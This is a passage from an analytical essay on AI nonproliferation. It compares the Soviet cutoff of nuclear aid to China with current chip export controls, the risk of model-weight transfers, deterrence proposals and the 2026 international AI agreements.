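| Nonproliferation treaty, 1968 | Nuclear powers willing to limit their own help, and material that inspectors could count | Inspection of large data centres |
| Supplier groups, from 1971 | Few suppliers, with both superpowers among them | Chip export controls, but without China |
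| China's accession, 1992 | A recognised place for China among the nuclear powers | An agreement that treats China as a leading AI power |

The Nonproliferation Treaty bars a supplier from giving finished weapons to any state, but it does not restrict other help to a state that counts as a nuclear power. Russia can therefore help China with a reactor that can produce plutonium for weapons, without the inspections that most countries would have to accept.

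### Proposals for AI

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an AI counterpart to the IAEA in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). This international authority could inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. Projects below the threshold would be exempt.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, protect model weights from theft, and make companies build safeguards into their models. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They mainly want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and they expect rival great powers to share that aim.

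Between the great powers they rely on deterrence. They expect a state that fears a rival's superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field, to sabotage the rival's data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
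2. China therefore attacks American AI projects, by hacking at first and perhaps later with missiles.
3. The United States slows down instead of risking a world war.

Delaney judges the first step about 70 per cent likely, and each of the others about 60 per cent likely if the steps before it hold. Multiplying these gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that the threat delays AI development by at least six months. The figures are one person's judgement, but they show that the argument can fail even if each step is more likely than not.

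One objection is that AI improves gradually, so neither side would know which advance should trigger an attack. Delaney replies that an unclear limit can also deter, and that a state could signal its limits by starting with small attacks. Another objection is that attacking a nuclear power's territory is too dangerous. LeMay's warning about acting without Moscow rested on a similar fear of escalation, even though China did not yet have the bomb in 1963.

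The American decision not to attack China is only partial evidence against the theory. Kennedy feared a nuclear China, but his officials did not expect it to end American power. A government that expected a rival's AI to do so might accept more risk to stop it. The intelligence failures are a more direct problem for the theory, because analysts who misjudged a factory as large as Lanzhou from aerial photographs could easily misjudge the progress of software inside a data centre.

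### Objections and replies

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn set out the general objection to this model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology that private companies develop for ordinary customers, and that it has no close equivalent to the scarce material on which nuclear controls depend. They prefer rules for particular uses of AI. Supporters of chip controls can answer that advanced chips are scarce, physical and made by few companies. That is a good reply for training the largest models, but a weaker one for drones, which run small models on cheap processors.

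In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while American companies obey the law. They also argue that nobody can verify limits on AI, because the same model can draft a legal document and plan a hacking campaign. They cite Atoms for Peace, the programme of civilian nuclear help that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, as a warning that cooperation can spread the technology it is supposed to control.

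Dodge and Hochberg are right that software is hard to inspect, but their historical examples are less convincing as a case against every agreement. The 1963 test ban did not require trust, because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests. Atoms for Peace is a mixed example, since most countries that received civilian nuclear help never sought a bomb. Dodge and Hochberg blame Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty on a lack of political will to enforce it, but Germany hid its tank, aircraft and gas training in the Soviet Union, which was not a party to the treaty. For AI shared between partners, the more useful lesson is that rules binding one state fail if its partner can host the forbidden work.

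Dodge and Hochberg would keep part of the nuclear model. They want the United States and its allies to deny chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and software to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which would restrict supply without a treaty. They cite estimates that the Western advantage in this equipment will halve in five to ten years, and think good enforcement could make it take ten. Their own examples show that enforcement has been poor. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking such chips through cloud services.

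Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks this kind of competition is itself the danger. He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, and argues that China has good reason to fear an American lead in AI. He proposes a new détente between the two powers based on AI arms control. This is more plausible for the largest models than for drones, which he has elsewhere called too widespread for the major powers to control fully. It also depends on verification that Dodge and Hochberg think is impossible.

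Vaynman and Volpe, who distinguish nuclear technology from AI in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI through verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets. This could work between governments that want others to know what they are using, but two governments hiding a transfer would leave out the watermark.

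### Will a supplier put a deal with its rival ahead of its ally?

The Soviet leadership gave the Geneva test-ban talks as its reason for withholding the teaching model in June 1959. If that was a real motive, it depended on Moscow wanting the treaty, on a bomb for China bearing directly on it, and on the possibility that Western governments would find out about the delivery.

A supplier can also hold back because it worries about setting a precedent. In September 1961 George McGhee, a senior State Department planner, suggested encouraging India to test a bomb before China did, and perhaps helping it. Rusk refused, writing that helping another country get the bomb "would start us down a jungle path from which I see no exit."

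Today China is the likely supplier, Russia its ally, and the United States its rival. Beijing has some reason to hold back chips from Russia, because it wants American trade and because captured drones can reveal where their processors came from. Washington could license advanced chips to China only if Beijing polices exports to Russia. No public account of this year's summits between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping mentions such a condition, so a transfer to Russia would not break any AI agreement between them.

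Restraint is less likely with model weights. A Chinese official could hand over a copy of a military model without leaving any customs record, and China would risk little because the transfer would be unlikely to come out. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing open-weight models, but that would damage their business abroad and would not prevent a private transfer.

Autonomous weapons are easier to observe once soldiers use them, and a government that denies taking sides risks more by sending finished weapons than by sending components. This gives China a reason to send parts and expertise instead, as it mostly seems to do. A deal with Washington might therefore change the form of Chinese help more than the amount.

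### Does a late cutoff still achieve anything?

The withdrawal of Soviet help probably delayed China's nuclear program by a year or two. An earlier withdrawal, before the enrichment machines reached Lanzhou, might have delayed it much longer.

A late cutoff of chips still has an effect, because demand for computing power keeps growing. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that China already has restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Washington cannot recall them, but if China received no more and could not make enough of its own, their share of world compute would fall by more than half each year. By contrast, the Lanzhou plant could keep producing uranium for new bombs without becoming obsolete.

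Once a supplier has given away a model's weights, it can withhold only the next version. Withholding that version matters little while open-weight models are nearly as good, unless the supplier trained it on classified data.

For autonomous weapons, the effect of a supplier's cutoff depends on how much the recipient can make itself. Russia would now suffer little if Iran cut off supplies, but if China did, Russian drone factories would soon run short of electronics.

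### Does exclusion strengthen the excluded state's resolve?

China's leaders had decided to build a bomb years before Moscow cut off aid, and the cutoff had a clearer effect on their methods than on their determination. The test ban also had little effect, because Chinese designers had a preliminary design for the bomb before the treaty existed.

China's pursuit of AI chips has followed a similar course. The Chinese government made semiconductor self-sufficiency a national goal in 2015, seven years before the US imposed broad controls on AI chips. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said there was a "paucity of orders" from China for the Nvidia H200, the best chip it may buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,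 Bessent says* (2026). Bessent has an interest in saying that the controls work. If the orders are as few as he says, China is behaving as Marshal Nie Rongzhen advised in 1960, when he told officials not to press Moscow for what it was refusing.

Ferguson fears a more dangerous reaction. Factories in Taiwan make nearly all the most advanced chips, so a China that cannot buy them has more reason to seek control of the island. This is speculative, since Beijing claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there. The nuclear embargo created no similar incentive, because China could not have obtained an American bomb by taking territory.

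Exclusion from American models has mostly changed how Chinese companies learn from them. Dodge and Hochberg say that China's DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the answers of Western models, although the American companies forbid this. They also cite reports that customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI barred the region. The ban was therefore too leaky to show what a real exclusion would do in the case of weights.

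Sanctions have pushed Russia towards China and Iran on autonomous weapons, much as the Western embargo of the 1950s pushed China towards Moscow. Denying technology to several states can therefore slow each of them while giving them all more reason to share what they have.

### Would current measures catch a transfer between partners?

American chip rules come closest to the nuclear nonproliferation model. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing export licences for some chips bound for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Exporters must name any intended remote users who are in Russia, Iran, North Korea or several other countries, or whose parent companies are based there, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.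 Whether this would expose a Russian laboratory planning to rent American chips in a Chinese data centre depends on the exporter knowing the customer's plans and the customer telling the truth.

On 16 November 2026 the department announced a rule that extends the controls to overseas data centres. It covers centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and Russia, as *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports. It also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies have 90 days to comply. The rule is already having an effect, as SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers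 have delayed or cancelled since it was announced. But it does not cover Chinese-made chips, and it will not stop the use of small processors in drones.

Talks between Washington and Beijing deal with dangers other than the spread of military AI. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. They also agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

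After Trump and Xi met again in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That promise covers how each state uses AI, so China could keep it and still give Russia AI software. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the same gathering while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Wider agreements will therefore have to begin without the United States or wait until it changes its position.

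| Measure | Who takes part | Would it catch a transfer between partners? |
|---|---|---|
| US chip rules, January and November 2026 | Exporters and data centres that use American chips | Partly for large chip purchases and rentals, not for weights or Chinese chips |
| US–China incident channel, September | The two governments | No, unless a transfer led to an incident |
| Trump and Xi on human involvement, November | The two presidents | No, because it covers use |
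| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | No, because it has no rule on transfers and China is outside |
| UN autonomous weapons decision, 21 November | Governments at the Geneva arms talks | Only if the future rules cover transfers |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | Nobody yet | Unknown, because no text exists |

The signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States or China, as The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts might help governments learn that someone had stolen a model, but if one ally deliberately gave a model to another, neither would report it as an incident.

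The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The nuclear powers took about six years to get from their first serious talks to the 1968 nonproliferation treaty, and they were negotiating over a technology that only a few states had.

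The decision on autonomous weapons could matter more for transfers. After 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules and gave their experts two years, The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules would be binding, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding ones. Most of the debate has been about how armies use these weapons. To reach the trade between Russia, China and Iran, the rules would also need to include a promise not to help others make the weapons, like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it would have to cover processors and software as well as finished drones.
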